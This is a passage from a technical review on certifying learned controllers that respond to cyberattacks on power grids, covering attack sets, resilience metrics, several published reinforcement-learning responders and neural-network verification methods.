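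How many customers have to lose power depends on the starting conditions. If the example's batteries are idle when the attacker adds 100 MW, they can cover all of it. If they are already supplying 150 MW, they have only 50 MW left, and the controller must disconnect 50 MW of customers until slower generators catch up. If they are already at full output, the controller must disconnect 100 MW of customers, which uses up the 20 MWh allowance in 12 minutes.

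Claims that state no requirement often give a score instead. In *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review of the field, Xie finds that many studies still judge AI for grids by accuracy, cost or tracking performance and do not translate its errors into consequences for voltage, frequency, reserves or restoration.

The reader needs the last part to judge how much to trust the rest. A proof covers every case in the model. A statistical bound limits how often failures occur. If n independent random trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so 3,000 clean trials put it below 0.1 per cent. A test record covers only the tests that somebody chose to run. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a long clean record depends on the world staying the same. A self-driving car's million safe miles may count for less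 once human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it. They consider tests alone inadequate against an attacker, who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

### A published claim with its parts filled in

*Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues, 2026) sets out nearly all of this in one calculation. It models the system with linear equations, in which the next state depends on the present state, the controller's action, ordinary disturbances and the attack. The defender chooses a region of states. The region is invariant if, from every state inside it, the controller has a permitted action that keeps the next state inside, whatever the disturbance and the attack. The region is therefore both where the system must start and where it must stay. The claim has no time limit, because every step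 ends in a state from which the controller can keep the system inside for another step.

The attacker sees the chosen region and then picks an attack set within a budget. The calculation returns a margin, ε, the largest distance by which the controller can keep the next state inside every boundary of the region. If ε is zero or more, the region is invariant. A negative ε means the claim fails, and its size is how far the boundaries would have to move outwards to contain the next state.

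A certificate must state what the controller knows when it acts. Athanasopoulos and colleagues compute one margin for a controller that sees the disturbance and the attack before it acts, and another for a controller that sees only the state. The second margin can never be larger than the first. Any certificate must also assume that the defender commits to one region before the kind of attack is chosen, as a real defender has to. Letting the defender pick a new region for each kind of attack would make the result look better than it should.

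The method is demonstrated on a load-frequency example under false data injection. It is exact for linear equations, but like the searches for the worst combination of outages, it shows only that a good action exists.

### Measuring service

Frequency is the easiest measure to check because it is nearly the same everywhere on a grid. The example's lower limit of 59.5 Hz is above the 59.3 Hz at which the first relays in Maiti and Dey's table disconnect customers, so the fixed protection should not act. Because the attacker's bias may make a meter show 59.55 Hz when the true value is 59.5 Hz, the controller has to keep its readings within a narrower band, from 59.55 to 60.45 Hz.

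A requirement that covers only frequency is not enough, as the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal showed. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), automatic load shedding started in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because the underlying problem was excessive voltage. Generators disconnected when voltage rose too high, which pushed it higher still. Load shedding, which cuts off customers, tends to make this worse because voltage rises on lightly loaded lines. The panel also found that Spain's upper voltage limit was too close to the level at which equipment disconnects. A requirement therefore needs a voltage band for each part of the grid, with limits well inside the settings that trip generators.

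The remaining measures describe what customers lose. Unserved energy adds up the missing power over time:

unserved energy = ∫ (power customers wanted − power they received) dt.

An allowance of 20 MWh permits a cut of 20 MW for an hour or 400 MW for three minutes, so a claim may also need to limit the number of customers disconnected, the depth of the drop and the recovery time.

Figures for most of these are available from Britain's power disruption of August 2019. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), the report of a joint committee of government, regulator and industry, gives the loss of generation as at least 2,000 MW, about twice the fast response the operator held. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays disconnected about 900 MW of demand. Frequency returned to normal within 5 minutes and every customer had power within 45, so the unserved energy from those cuts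 was no more than 675 MWh. But rail delays lasted into Sunday, two days later. E3C attributes the wider disruption to faulty backup supplies and to safety systems at railways and other services that reacted to the disturbance. Unserved energy does not include harm to customers who never lost their supply, which is a further reason to limit frequency and voltage directly.

### The resilience curve

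Engineers plot these losses on a resilience curve, which shows a grid's performance over time as it falls from normal and recovers. Early versions treated the loss as a triangle, with a sudden drop and a steady climb back. According to *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023), researchers later adopted a trapezoid, which also shows a gradual decline and the time spent at the bottom. The trapezoid suits attacks better, because an attacker who still has access can prolong either stage.

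Dobson (2023), in *Models, metrics, and their formulas for typical electric power system resilience events*, measures the curve by its area, its lowest point (the nadir) and its duration. The area has a simple formula:

area = n × (average restoration time − average outage time),

where n is the number of customers or pieces of equipment that went out. Reducing n by 10 per cent therefore does as much for the area as restoring everything 10 per cent faster. A responder that acts in the first seconds can mainly reduce n, while repair crews shorten the average restoration time.

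Dobson also gives typical values for large transmission outages in North America, with 14 pieces of equipment failing over 2.7 hours. From these, his formulas give a nadir of about 10 pieces out at once and an area of about 230 equipment-hours. Half of the restorations happen within about 5 hours of the first one, but reaching 95 per cent takes 67 hours. A claimed time to recovery therefore means little unless the certificate also states how much has to recover.

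Resilience overlaps with two older ideas, reliability and robustness. Reliability means satisfactory service over the long run, and utilities usually report it as the average number and length of interruptions per customer. Such averages hide rare disasters. The 2019 cuts come to less than two minutes per customer when spread over roughly 30 million British customers. *On the Definition of Cyber-Physical Resilience in Power Systems* (Arghandeh, von Meier and colleagues, 2015) defines robustness as the ability to keep working through a given set of disturbances.

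*Power System Resilience*, by Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, presents the definition of resilience from CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers. Resilience is the ability to limit "the extent, severity and duration of system degradation" after an extreme event. Unlike the usual pass-or-fail test for single failures, this definition allows some loss of service, and resilience depends on how much is lost. The example claim is a robustness claim because it covers a given set of attacks, but its 20 MWh allowance for lost supply comes from the idea of resilience.

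### Safe frequency against continued supply

Suppose the attacker switches on the full 100 MW while the batteries are supplying 150 MW. The table compares two responses, assuming that both take effect in time and disconnect only blocks that contain none of the attacker's appliances.

| | Large cut | Small cut |
|---|---|---|
| Demand disconnected | 25%, or 250 MW | 5%, or 50 MW |
| Length of the cut | 1 hour | 20 minutes |
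| Battery output | falls from 150 MW to 0 | rises from 150 to 200 MW |
| Frequency | within the band | within the band |
| Unserved energy | 250 MWh | about 17 MWh |
| Result | fails | passes |

The large cut leaves 150 MW too much power on the grid, and the batteries correct this by no longer discharging. Both responses would satisfy a certificate that covered only frequency, although the large cut deprives customers of fifteen times as much energy as the small one. Training a controller only to hold frequency near 60 Hz does not favor the smaller cut, and the controller may well learn the larger one because it leaves more battery power in reserve.

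A controller can also err by refusing to disconnect anyone, because that can end in a blackout for everyone. According to UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, the British relays' cut arguably prevented a complete collapse. MacIver and colleagues (2021), in *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system*, simulated the event and concluded that better provision of fast response could have avoided the cut. Load shedding can be the right action even when better preparation would have prevented the emergency, so a failed requirement may indicate a shortage of reserves rather than a bad controller.

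The small cut has so far satisfied the claim for only one attack, but the certificate has to cover all of them. The attacker could switch the appliances off, wait until customers are reconnected, and switch the appliances on again within the same hour. A second 20-minute cut would bring the total to 33 MWh, and the claim would fail. The controller could avoid this by keeping the extra generators running after the first wave, so that the batteries have enough capacity to cover the second.

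The one-hour limit has a loophole too. A controller could drain the batteries for 60 minutes and disconnect a quarter of the grid in the 61st. The claim should therefore also set conditions for the end of the hour, for instance that every customer is reconnected and the batteries have enough charge to handle another attack.

### Who should choose the attack set

A controller is easier to certify against a smaller set of attacks, so the company that builds it should not choose the set alone. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that collective deliberation should ideally settle how much risk society accepts. For a grid, the operator could identify which batteries share a control platform, security agencies could report what attackers have managed elsewhere, and a regulator could weigh the cost to customers. That cost matters because Ciapessoni and colleagues consider it technically and economically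 unworkable to secure a grid fully against multiple outages. Britain already handles accidental losses in a similar way. NESO proposes a policy, and Ofgem decides on it after consultation.

Open consultation about attacks tells attackers what the grid cannot withstand. The regulator could publish the method and keep the figures confidential, but this would help only somewhat, given how much Brown and colleagues found in public sources.

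Whoever chooses the attack set and the requirement should fix both before anyone checks the controller, starting from legal limits where they exist. Otherwise a failed check creates pressure to change them. In one published case, researchers loosened a requirement after a neural network failed it.

### Attacks just outside the set

If a certificate covers disturbances of up to 100 MW, an attacker who learns this will look for a way to cause a larger one. Arghandeh and colleagues argue that making a network more robust against one set of disturbances makes it more fragile against others. They state this as a general claim, without measurements, and it cannot hold for every defence, since spare reserves help against most kinds of loss. It is more plausible for a learned controller, which may respond well to the attacks it trained on but erratically to slightly different ones.

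One reply is to require graceful degradation, meaning that service gets worse gradually as the attack grows. In the example, an attack of 120 MW would force the controller to disconnect 70 MW for 20 minutes, or about 23 MWh, which exceeds the limit but is far from a disaster. The certificate could allow at most 20 + (a − 100)/3 MWh for an attack of a megawatts, up to some larger size. Verification methods can support such guarantees. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), on networks that choose generator settings, notes that a certified bound is useful even when it exceeds an operating limit, because it still caps how severe the violation can be. The negative margin of Athanasopoulos and colleagues gives a weaker guarantee because it bounds only the next step.

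A promise of graceful degradation is a claim about a larger attack set and needs evidence over that whole set. Operators can therefore state several claims in layers, each with its own attack set and requirement. Ciapessoni and colleagues describe the same arrangement for faults, with a strict criterion for ordinary events and a weaker one for severe ones. For the example grid, the layers might look like this.

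| Load the attacker can switch | Frequency | Unserved energy in the first hour |
|---|---|---|
| up to 50 MW | 59.5 to 60.5 Hz | none |
| up to 100 MW | 59.5 to 60.5 Hz | at most 20 MWh |
| up to 200 MW | 58.5 to 61.5 Hz, back in the normal band within a minute | at most 80 MWh |

If an attack slightly exceeds 100 MW, a weaker guarantee now applies instead of none. The outermost layer still has a limit, but an attacker needs twice as many appliances to reach it.

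Layers work less well when an attack is of a kind the attack set does not include. If an intruder takes over the batteries, the 100 MW limit and the three rows do not apply, because the attack set does not cover batteries. The certificate should therefore list the kinds of attack it leaves out, so that the operator knows where other defences are needed.

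## How attack responders are built and what their designers prove

Long before anyone checks a controller, its designers decide what it observes, what it can change, how to score it, which simulator to train it in and which attacks to include. Whether the controller can satisfy a certificate depends on these choices, and each one limits what anyone can later prove about it.

### The parts of an attack responder

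An attack responder may observe the whole grid or a single device. A responder in a control room can use voltages and power flows from across the grid, but an attacker can mislead it by falsifying any of them. A responder inside a solar inverter, the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid, can measure the local voltage without a communication link but has no data on the rest of the network.

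Most designs control only one or two kinds of equipment. Some change battery output or inverter settings. Maiti and Dey's responder trips generators and disconnects load. The controllers compared by Omnes and colleagues rearrange the connections between lines. A battery's rated power limits the harm from wrong orders to it, whereas a controller that can open any breaker could black out a whole area.

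The reward combines several aims in one number, so the designers must decide how much extra cost to accept to avoid an overloaded line. A controller with a high score may still break a limit occasionally if doing so improves the rest of its score enough. The simulator matters just as much, because some simulators calculate only the state the grid settles into. A controller trained in one of these never experiences frequency falling too fast. It also never practices against attacks that the designers left out.

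### Training batteries to replace lost generators

Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues describe a responder that directs large batteries after an attacker has cut the output of several generators. Each training case takes three calculations.

1. An optimiser finds the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand while keeping line flows within their ratings and voltages between 95 and 105 per cent of nominal.
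2. A second optimisation plays the attacker. For each vulnerable generator i, it chooses the share of output to remove, yᵢ, between 0 and 1, and these shares may add up to at most K. A generator producing 50 MW drops to 30 MW if yᵢ is 0.4. The attacker tries to maximise the cost of running the grid plus penalties for overloaded lines and bad voltages. One generator that the attacker cannot touch, called the slack generator, makes up the shortfall.
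3. With the attack fixed, the batteries respond so as to minimise

cost = battery operation + slack generation + ξ₁ × worst line overload + ξ₂ × worst voltage violation,

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ set how heavily violations count.

Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues train a neural network to solve the third problem. An optimiser could solve it too, but they consider that too slow for an emergency. On a test grid with 30 junctions, the network takes in 95 numbers: the size of the voltage, its timing and the net power at each junction, and the charge in each of five batteries. It returns 15 numbers, which set the charging, discharging and reactive power of each battery. Reactive power is the part of the flow that swings back and forth without delivering energy, and it helps control voltage. The reward is the negative of the cost above.

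The model has no load shedding. Its equations require the grid to meet all demand, so unserved energy is always zero. They also describe only steady states and assume that the slack generator corrects frequency. A certificate based on this model could cover voltages and line flows, but not frequency or unserved energy.

The attack set is smaller than the term N-K suggests. The attacker can reach only generators at junctions that also have a battery, so every generator it shuts down has a battery at the same junction. The second test grid, with 57 junctions, has four such sites, and K is 4. If each has one generator, the attacker can shut down all four. On the 30-junction grid, there are only five ways to shut down four out of five generators.

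The attacks in training may also not be the worst ones in this set. The solver improves a solution step by step, and with equations this nonlinear it can stop at an attack that is only better than similar ones. The attacker's formula, as printed, also counts the smallest line overload on the grid instead of the largest, and the smallest is zero unless every line is overloaded at once. This may be a misprint, but if the software follows the formula, the attacker is in effect only raising costs.

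The controller depends on readings from every junction, but the simulator always gives it true ones. The attack set therefore excludes the matched false readings that Liu and colleagues described.

### Correcting unsafe actions during training

Reinforcement learning tries out random variations, and some of these break limits. To deal with this, Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues compute the projection of each proposed action, meaning the closest action that satisfies every limit. They then mix the two:

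action used = β × proposed action + (1 − β) × closest safe action.

The weight β rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 100,000 of 200,000 training steps. Suppose the network outputs a battery discharge rate of 60 MW when the line can carry only 40 MW. At the start of training, the battery discharges at 40 MW. At step 25,000 it discharges at 45 MW, and from step 100,000 it discharges at 60 MW unless the network has learned to output a lower rate.

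The correction is removed because a network that always has its mistakes corrected never needs to learn the limits, and because finding the closest safe action takes too long in an emergency. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues also say that the mixing keeps all of training safe, but it does not in the example, where 45 MW is already too much for the line. Mixing in an unsafe proposal gives an unsafe action as soon as β is above zero, which is harmless in a simulator but would do harm on a real grid.

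Training teaches the limits through the quantity that the network learns to minimise, known as an augmented Lagrangian:

loss = −Q + λ·h + μ·v + (ρ/2)(‖h‖² + ‖v‖²).

Here Q is a second network's estimate of future reward, h is the error in equations that must balance, and v is the amount by which the action exceeds each limit. The multipliers λ and μ weight the penalties for violations. The weight on a limit rises for as long as the network keeps breaking that limit, up to a cap. The constant ρ sets an additional penalty that grows with the square of the violation. After training, the network acts without the projection, so nothing corrects a wrong output before it reaches the batteries.

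### Results on two small grids

Training the network took 27.6 hours, and each decision then took 0.21 milliseconds. On attacks that were not in its training data, the network broke no limits, and its costs differed from the optimiser's by an average of 5.2 per cent on the 30-junction grid and 2.04 per cent on the 57-junction grid.

Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues give the number of test scenarios as 5,000 in one place and 500 in another. By the 3/n rule, 500 trials without a failure would put the true failure rate below 0.6 per cent, and 5,000 would put it below 0.06 per cent. Both bounds hold only for attacks drawn at random from the same source as the test scenarios.

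The response time covers only the network's calculation. A control room that receives readings every two seconds waits about 10,000 times longer for new data than the network takes to process it. The direct optimiser had 817 times the network's computational burden. If that is a ratio of running times, the optimiser needed about 0.17 seconds, which would be fast enough for a control room running a grid this small. The network's speed would matter more on a national grid, where optimisation takes longer, but the researchers did not test one.

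In the main worked example, the attack lowers the voltage at the worst-hit junction from 101 to 97 per cent of nominal, and the batteries bring it back to 101. But 97 per cent is still within the permitted range. The line flows are better evidence. The lines shown normally carry between 8 and 35 MW, but the attack pushes one line to about 252 MW, and the batteries bring the flow back to an acceptable level.

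The batteries are also very large. Each holds 1,000 MWh, starts 90 per cent full and delivers between 30 and 80 MW, so it could run at full power for roughly 11 to 30 hours. Most grid batteries last only a few hours. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the harder case in which the batteries are nearly empty when the attack begins.

### What the theorems prove

Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues prove two main theorems. The first is that, if training continues indefinitely, any weights it settles towards are a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero or a further step would leave the permitted range of weights. Such a network could be the best possible or a mediocre one that small adjustments fail to improve. The researchers acknowledge that the result is local and that a global one would need assumptions incompatible with the nonlinear power-flow equations.

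The second theorem limits how far the controller can exceed its limits at a stationary point. For any tolerance ε, the violation is at most ε if the penalty is large enough. For limits such as line ratings, the condition is

ρ ≥ M ÷ ε,

where M is the cap on the prices μ. If M is 10 and the tolerance is 0.01, ρ must be at least 1,000. A similar condition applies to the balance equations.

Both theorems depend on assumptions that the system may not meet.

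| Assumption | How it fits the system |
|---|---|
| The network's output changes smoothly, without kinks | The network uses max(x, 0), which has a kink at zero |
| The limits in force constrain the network in independent ways | The paper defends this for normal operation, but the controller acts after an attack |
| The weights stay within a bounded region | The published algorithm has no step to enforce this |
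| The prices λ and μ stay bounded | The algorithm caps them |
| Some action satisfies every limit with room to spare (second theorem only) | A severe enough attack may leave no such action |

The proofs have gaps too. The first shows that the loss falls while the penalty weights stay fixed, but training keeps changing them. The second proves a bound of ε × √m for m limits taken together, although the theorem states a bound of ε. With 100 limits, the proven bound is ten times looser than the stated one. More careful assumptions might repair these gaps.

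Even with the gaps repaired, the theorems would not certify the controller. They describe where ideal training would end, whereas the actual training stopped after 200,000 steps. The reward had levelled off by then, but that does not show the weights had reached a stationary point. The theorems also define the loss for one grid state at a time, while a single set of weights has to work in every state.

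A certificate needs a check of the finished network over a whole range of inputs, as Maiti and Dey attempted with their protection agent.

### Resetting solar inverters

Earlier work gave the responder less information and a narrower task. Roberts, Ngo and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation*, considered an attacker who has already taken over some of the solar inverters on a local network. DER stands for distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels. An attacker who breaks into a company that manages inverters remotely could change the settings of many of them, as with grid batteries.

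Each inverter adjusts its reactive power as the local voltage changes, and reduces its real power when the voltage is too high. Five voltage values define both rules. If these values are badly chosen, each correction pushes the voltage too far and triggers an opposite correction, so the voltage begins to oscillate.

The responder changes the same five values, but only on the inverters that the attacker does not control. To measure the oscillation, a filter removes the steady part of the voltage, squares what is left and averages it over time. The result is zero for a steady voltage and increases with the size of the swings.

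Roberts and colleagues trained a single agent on the average of the observations from all the healthy inverters, and applied the same changes to each of them. They then put a copy of the agent in each inverter, where it acts only on local readings. The copies can therefore make different changes at the same time, which never happened in training. A certificate would have to cover all the copies acting together, because the single agent's behaviour in training does not show how they interact.

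The responder reacts to sustained oscillation, whatever the cause, and does not try to detect an intrusion, so it doesn't have to tell attacks from accidents within seconds. Its designers intend it to leave the inverters' response to ordinary faults unchanged. A follow-up, *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies* (2022), also has the agent adjust healthy inverters, but the agent is meant to reduce voltage imbalances as well as oscillations.

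Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues object that this line of research has mainly considered simple random attacks and cannot guarantee that the grid recovers. In *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize it for treating an attack as a random disturbance and not modeling what the attacker wants.

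### Hidden signals in a virtual power plant

A virtual power plant is a fleet of small devices, such as solar panels and batteries, that a company runs as if it were one power station. The company usually does not know the layout of the local network. Algikar and colleagues designed a defence that works without it. The operator adds small, secret changes to the power of some devices and looks for their effect on the voltage at others:

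voltage change ≈ xₚ × change in real power + x_q × change in reactive power + noise.

The operator estimates the coefficients xₚ and x_q from earlier responses. If the expected pattern is missing, someone may have falsified the readings, overridden the commands or blocked the data. The defence is meant to recognise these three attacks.

A larger signal is easier to detect but disturbs the voltage more. To choose the signal's size, the software continually estimates how aggressive and how stealthy the attacker is. It models a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds, and calculates the best signal against that kind of attacker. A reinforcement-learning agent then adjusts the signal, and its reward falls as the signal moves further from the calculated one.

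Algikar and colleagues tested the system on simulated local networks with 13 and 123 junctions. They used macro-F1 to measure how well it sorted attacks into the three types. This score penalises both missed and mislabelled attacks and equals 1 if every label is right. The best version scored between 0.65 and 0.72. With random secret signals, the system scored between 0.61 and 0.67 on the small network, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. On the large network, it scored only about 0.5 with random signals, so the learned choice of signal seems to help more there. Algikar and colleagues did not test coordinated attacks on several devices.

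Their first theorem shows that the game has an equilibrium, meaning that each side has a best choice given how the other will respond. This follows from bounded choices and continuous payoffs, but it does not ensure that the software finds the equilibrium. The second theorem says that the agent's signal differs from the game's suggestion by at most

L ÷ λ_D,

where L limits how steeply the rest of the reward changes with the signal and λ_D is the weight on following the suggestion. With L = 2 and λ_D = 20, the difference is at most 0.1.

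The theorem uses this to bound the average loss in the defender's score. The proof assumes that the agent exactly maximizes its reward, which training does not guarantee. The average is taken over the defender's beliefs about the attacker, so the bound may mean little if the attacker has misled the defender. The score measures how well the system detects attacks at an acceptable cost, not whether customers have power. The system is strictly a detector for an attack responder to use, because something else has to act on the alarm.

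### Shuffling the sensors

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) is also meant to expose tampering, but by changing the labels that tell the control room which sensor sent each reading. This is a moving-target defence, which keeps changing something the attacker depends on. The paper assumes an attacker who can read every measurement, knows how the control room checks for errors and falsifies readings to pass those checks.

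The earlier junction with three meters shows why this can work. Adding 30 MW to the first line's reading and to the total left the mismatch at 1 MW. If the labels have changed so that the second increase is added to the second line's reading instead of the total, the control room sees 130 and 80 MW on the two lines but only 151 MW for their total. The mismatch rises to 59 MW, which the error check catches.

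Every three seconds, a neural network decides how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how the control room should restore their order. One method takes less than 2 milliseconds and uses a secret number shared by the control room and the equipment that collects the readings. In the other, the control room predicts what each sensor should read and matches the predictions to the data. This method needs no secret number, but took about 90 milliseconds on a 14-junction grid.

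Haider and colleagues count an attack as stealthy if it reaches its intended sensor and escapes detection. On the 14-junction grid, 31.6 per cent of false readings reached their targets and the check missed 6.9 per cent of the tampered sensors. Multiplying the two gives a stealthy attack rate of 2.2 per cent. The table compares fixed test attacks with a learned attacker that observes some of the defender's latest choices. The estimate error is the difference between the recovered and true readings at the sensors under attack.

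| Test grid | Stealthy, fixed attacks | Stealthy, learned attacker | Estimate error, fixed attacks | Estimate error, learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 junctions | 2.2% | 2.6% | 14.6% | 38.2% |
| 57 junctions | 2.9% | 1.8% | 31.9% | 57.8% |
| 118 junctions | 1.7% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 20.6% |

Few attacks go undetected, but the learned attacker does far more damage to the estimates. Haider and colleagues report an increase of up to 2.6 times, although their figures for the 118-junction grid show a fourfold increase. This damage may matter more to an attack responder than the detection rate, because the responder has to choose an action from those estimates even after an alarm.

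If the secret is stolen, this kind of defence can be worse than none. When 20 per cent of sensors were shuffled and only the secret was used to restore them, 46 per cent of attacks were stealthy after the theft, compared with 31 per cent without shuffling. Combining the secret with prediction should limit the damage, but Haider and colleagues leave measuring this to future work.

Their trained network nevertheless relied on the secret for 69 to 88 per cent of the shuffled sensors. This is probably because the reward penalises delay and the assumed attacker cannot steal the secret, so relying on it carried no penalty in training. A learned controller can thus come to depend on the parts of the grid that its designers assumed to be safe.

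Haider and colleagues offer test results but no formal guarantee. In a hardware-in-the-loop test with 18 virtual sensors and one physical sensor, the detection rate reached 83 per cent by the end of the session, compared with about 93 per cent in simulation.

### Frozen and continually learning controllers

A proof about a neural network applies to one set of weights. Mazaheri Khamaneh et al. and Roberts et al. trained their controllers and then used them unchanged. Haider et al. also kept the weights fixed during their tests and moved the network to the hardware without retraining. They trained the defender further only before the test against the learned attacker. They call their defence adaptive because the shuffling depends on the latest readings, but the rule for choosing it stays the same.

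The virtual power plant that Algikar and colleagues describe is harder to classify because the deployed agent's weights are fixed but its beliefs about the attacker change with experience. The same voltage reading can therefore lead to different signals on different days. A certificate could handle this by treating the beliefs as another input, provided it covered every belief that an attacker could induce.

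Algikar and colleagues also propose re-estimating the voltage coefficients when the network changes. If an operator did this during an unnoticed attack, the detector would learn the tampered response as normal. To avoid this, they use only data from normal operation, which requires someone to know that operation is normal.

If the controller's weights keep changing, a proof about earlier weights may no longer hold. The changes also give an attacker a new way to influence the controller. The attacker could use repeated mild attacks, in which load shedding turns out to be unnecessary, to teach it to hold back on shedding load, and then launch a severe attack.

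Algikar and colleagues argue that attackers can learn to evade a policy that never changes. Frozen controllers do have this weakness, but an operator can reduce it by training a new version offline and checking it before installation. Attackers can still exploit what they have learned until the next version is installed.

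## Checking the neural network's outputs

Once training has stopped, a neural network is a fixed formula, and engineers can calculate limits on its outputs before they install it. Testing can only try inputs one at a time. The battery controller of Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues takes 95 numbers, and trying just ten values of each would take 10⁹⁵ runs. A verifier is a program that covers a continuous range of inputs in one calculation. It takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that

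f(x) is in S for every x in X.

For an attack responder, the input set X might contain all readings with frequency above 60.2 Hz, and the set of allowed outputs S might exclude load shedding, because disconnecting customers would raise the frequency further. The proof covers falsified readings as well as true ones, as long as they lie in X. If the requirement fails, some verifiers return a counterexample, which is an input in X for which the network's output falls outside S. Engineers can confirm the failure by running the network once on that input.

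### Intervals

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

Here x could be a scaled frequency deviation, and the output could be the share of a battery's rated power that the controller uses. Each term uses the function max(x, 0), known as a ReLU (rectified linear unit). The output is the absolute value of x, so it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the output must never exceed 1.

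Interval arithmetic computes lower and upper bounds on each value in the network, one operation at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This bound is valid, because the true range lies inside it, but it is too loose to prove the requirement. The method treats the two terms as independent, although they cannot both equal 1 for the same x.

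Splitting the inputs at x = 0 recovers the output's exact range. For x between 0 and 1, the first term equals x and the second is zero, so the output lies between 0 and 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and the second equals −x, so the output again lies between 0 and 1.

Interval arithmetic takes little more computation than running the network twice. But its bounds get looser with each layer, and in a large network they may become too wide to be useful.

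### Straight lines

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each value depends on the input. It encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. If the value z entering a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l) ÷ (u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their sum is exactly 1 because the x cancels out, so the method proves the requirement without splitting anything.

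The lower bound depends on the choice of slopes. If both lower lines have the same α, they add up to 0, which is exact. With slopes of 1 and 0, they add up to x, which only shows that the output is at least −1. CROWN, a widely used method of this type, sets the slopes by a fixed rule, and its variant α-CROWN adjusts them to tighten the bound.

Even with the best slopes, the upper bound can be higher than the output's true maximum. For example, the output max(x, 0) − max(x − 0.5, 0) rises with x and then stays at 0.5, much as a battery's output stops rising at its limit. For x between −1 and 1, the tightest upper bound from these lines is 0.75. A verifier that used only linear bounds would therefore have to return "unknown" when checking whether the output stays below 0.6, even though it does.

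### Exact answers

Mixed-integer encoding gives each ReLU a switch r, which is either 0 or 1. If y is the output of the ReLU, four conditions describe it exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·r, and y ≤ z − l(1 − r).

The conditions force y to be 0 when the switch r is 0, and to equal z when r is 1. A general-purpose optimiser then searches over inputs and switch settings to find the network's exact maximum output and an input that produces it. But 50 uncertain units have more than 10¹⁵ combinations of settings, so the search may take hours even though the optimiser can rule out many combinations at once.

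The star-set method computes the full set of possible outputs instead of looking for one extreme point. A star set consists of a centre and several directions, with linear limits on how far the set extends along them. Multiplying by a layer's weights transforms the centre and directions exactly. At a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, the method cuts the set in two and handles each part separately. In the first example, it cuts the line from −1 to 1 at zero, and each half produces outputs from 0 to 1. A later calculation can use the resulting output set as its starting point, but the number of sets can double at every ReLU that requires a cut.

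Branch and bound saves work by splitting the problem only when necessary. It first computes linear bounds for the whole input set. If these are too loose, it picks one ReLU, splits the problem into a positive and a negative case, and computes new bounds for each. In the battery example, one split at x = 0 lowers the bound from 0.75 to the exact 0.5. The β-CROWN method works this way and runs on graphics processors. With enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample, but hard cases can need a huge number of splits.

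| Method | Upper bound when the true maximum is 1 | Upper bound when the true maximum is 0.5 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 1 | Bounds get looser with every layer |
| Linear bounds | 1 | 0.75 | Some questions remain undecided |
| Mixed-integer encoding | 1 | 0.5 | Search time can grow exponentially |
| Star sets | 1 | 0.5 | The number of sets can double at each unit |
| Branch and bound | 1 | 0.5 | Hard cases need many splits |

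### Sizes and times on power grids

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) applies mixed-integer encoding to networks that label a grid's operating point as safe or unsafe under the N-1 rule. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) uses branch and bound to verify networks that choose each generator's output. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (Su and Zhao, 2024) verifies a network that predicts whether generators will stay in step after a fault.

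| Work | Grid | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | 9 junctions | 3 layers of 50 units | 473 seconds for the hardest question, 2.1 after pruning |
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | 162 junctions | 4 layers of 100 units | Unsolved after 50 minutes, 22 seconds after pruning |
| Chevalier and colleagues | 300 junctions | 10 layers, 1,000 units in all | 18 seconds |
| Su and Zhao | 500 junctions | 5 layers | 0.2 seconds on average |

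These times can't be compared directly because the questions and computers differ. Verification difficulty also depends more on the number of uncertain ReLUs than on the number of junctions in the grid, so a small neural network for a large grid can be easier to verify than a large neural network for a small grid.

Pruning means setting the smallest weights to zero and retraining the network. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis removed 80 per cent of the weights, which lowered accuracy on the 9-junction grid only from 98.3 to 97.8 per cent. They also used interval arithmetic to narrow the range of each ReLU before the search. This usually helped, but it lengthened the 473-second run to 818 seconds. The choice of network can matter more than the choice of verifier, so a designer who wants a certificate should plan for verification during training.

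For the 300-junction grid, Chevalier and colleagues let every load vary by up to 25 per cent and asked whether the network would ever order a generator above its limit. To check all 68 generators together, they used the identity

min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0).

One extra ReLU is enough to compute the smaller of the margins left on two generators. Repeating this comparison pair by pair gives the smallest margin on the grid, and if that margin is negative, some generator has exceeded its limit. The added operations are network layers, so the verifier can handle them like any others. A general-purpose optimiser failed to settle the hardest case within an hour.

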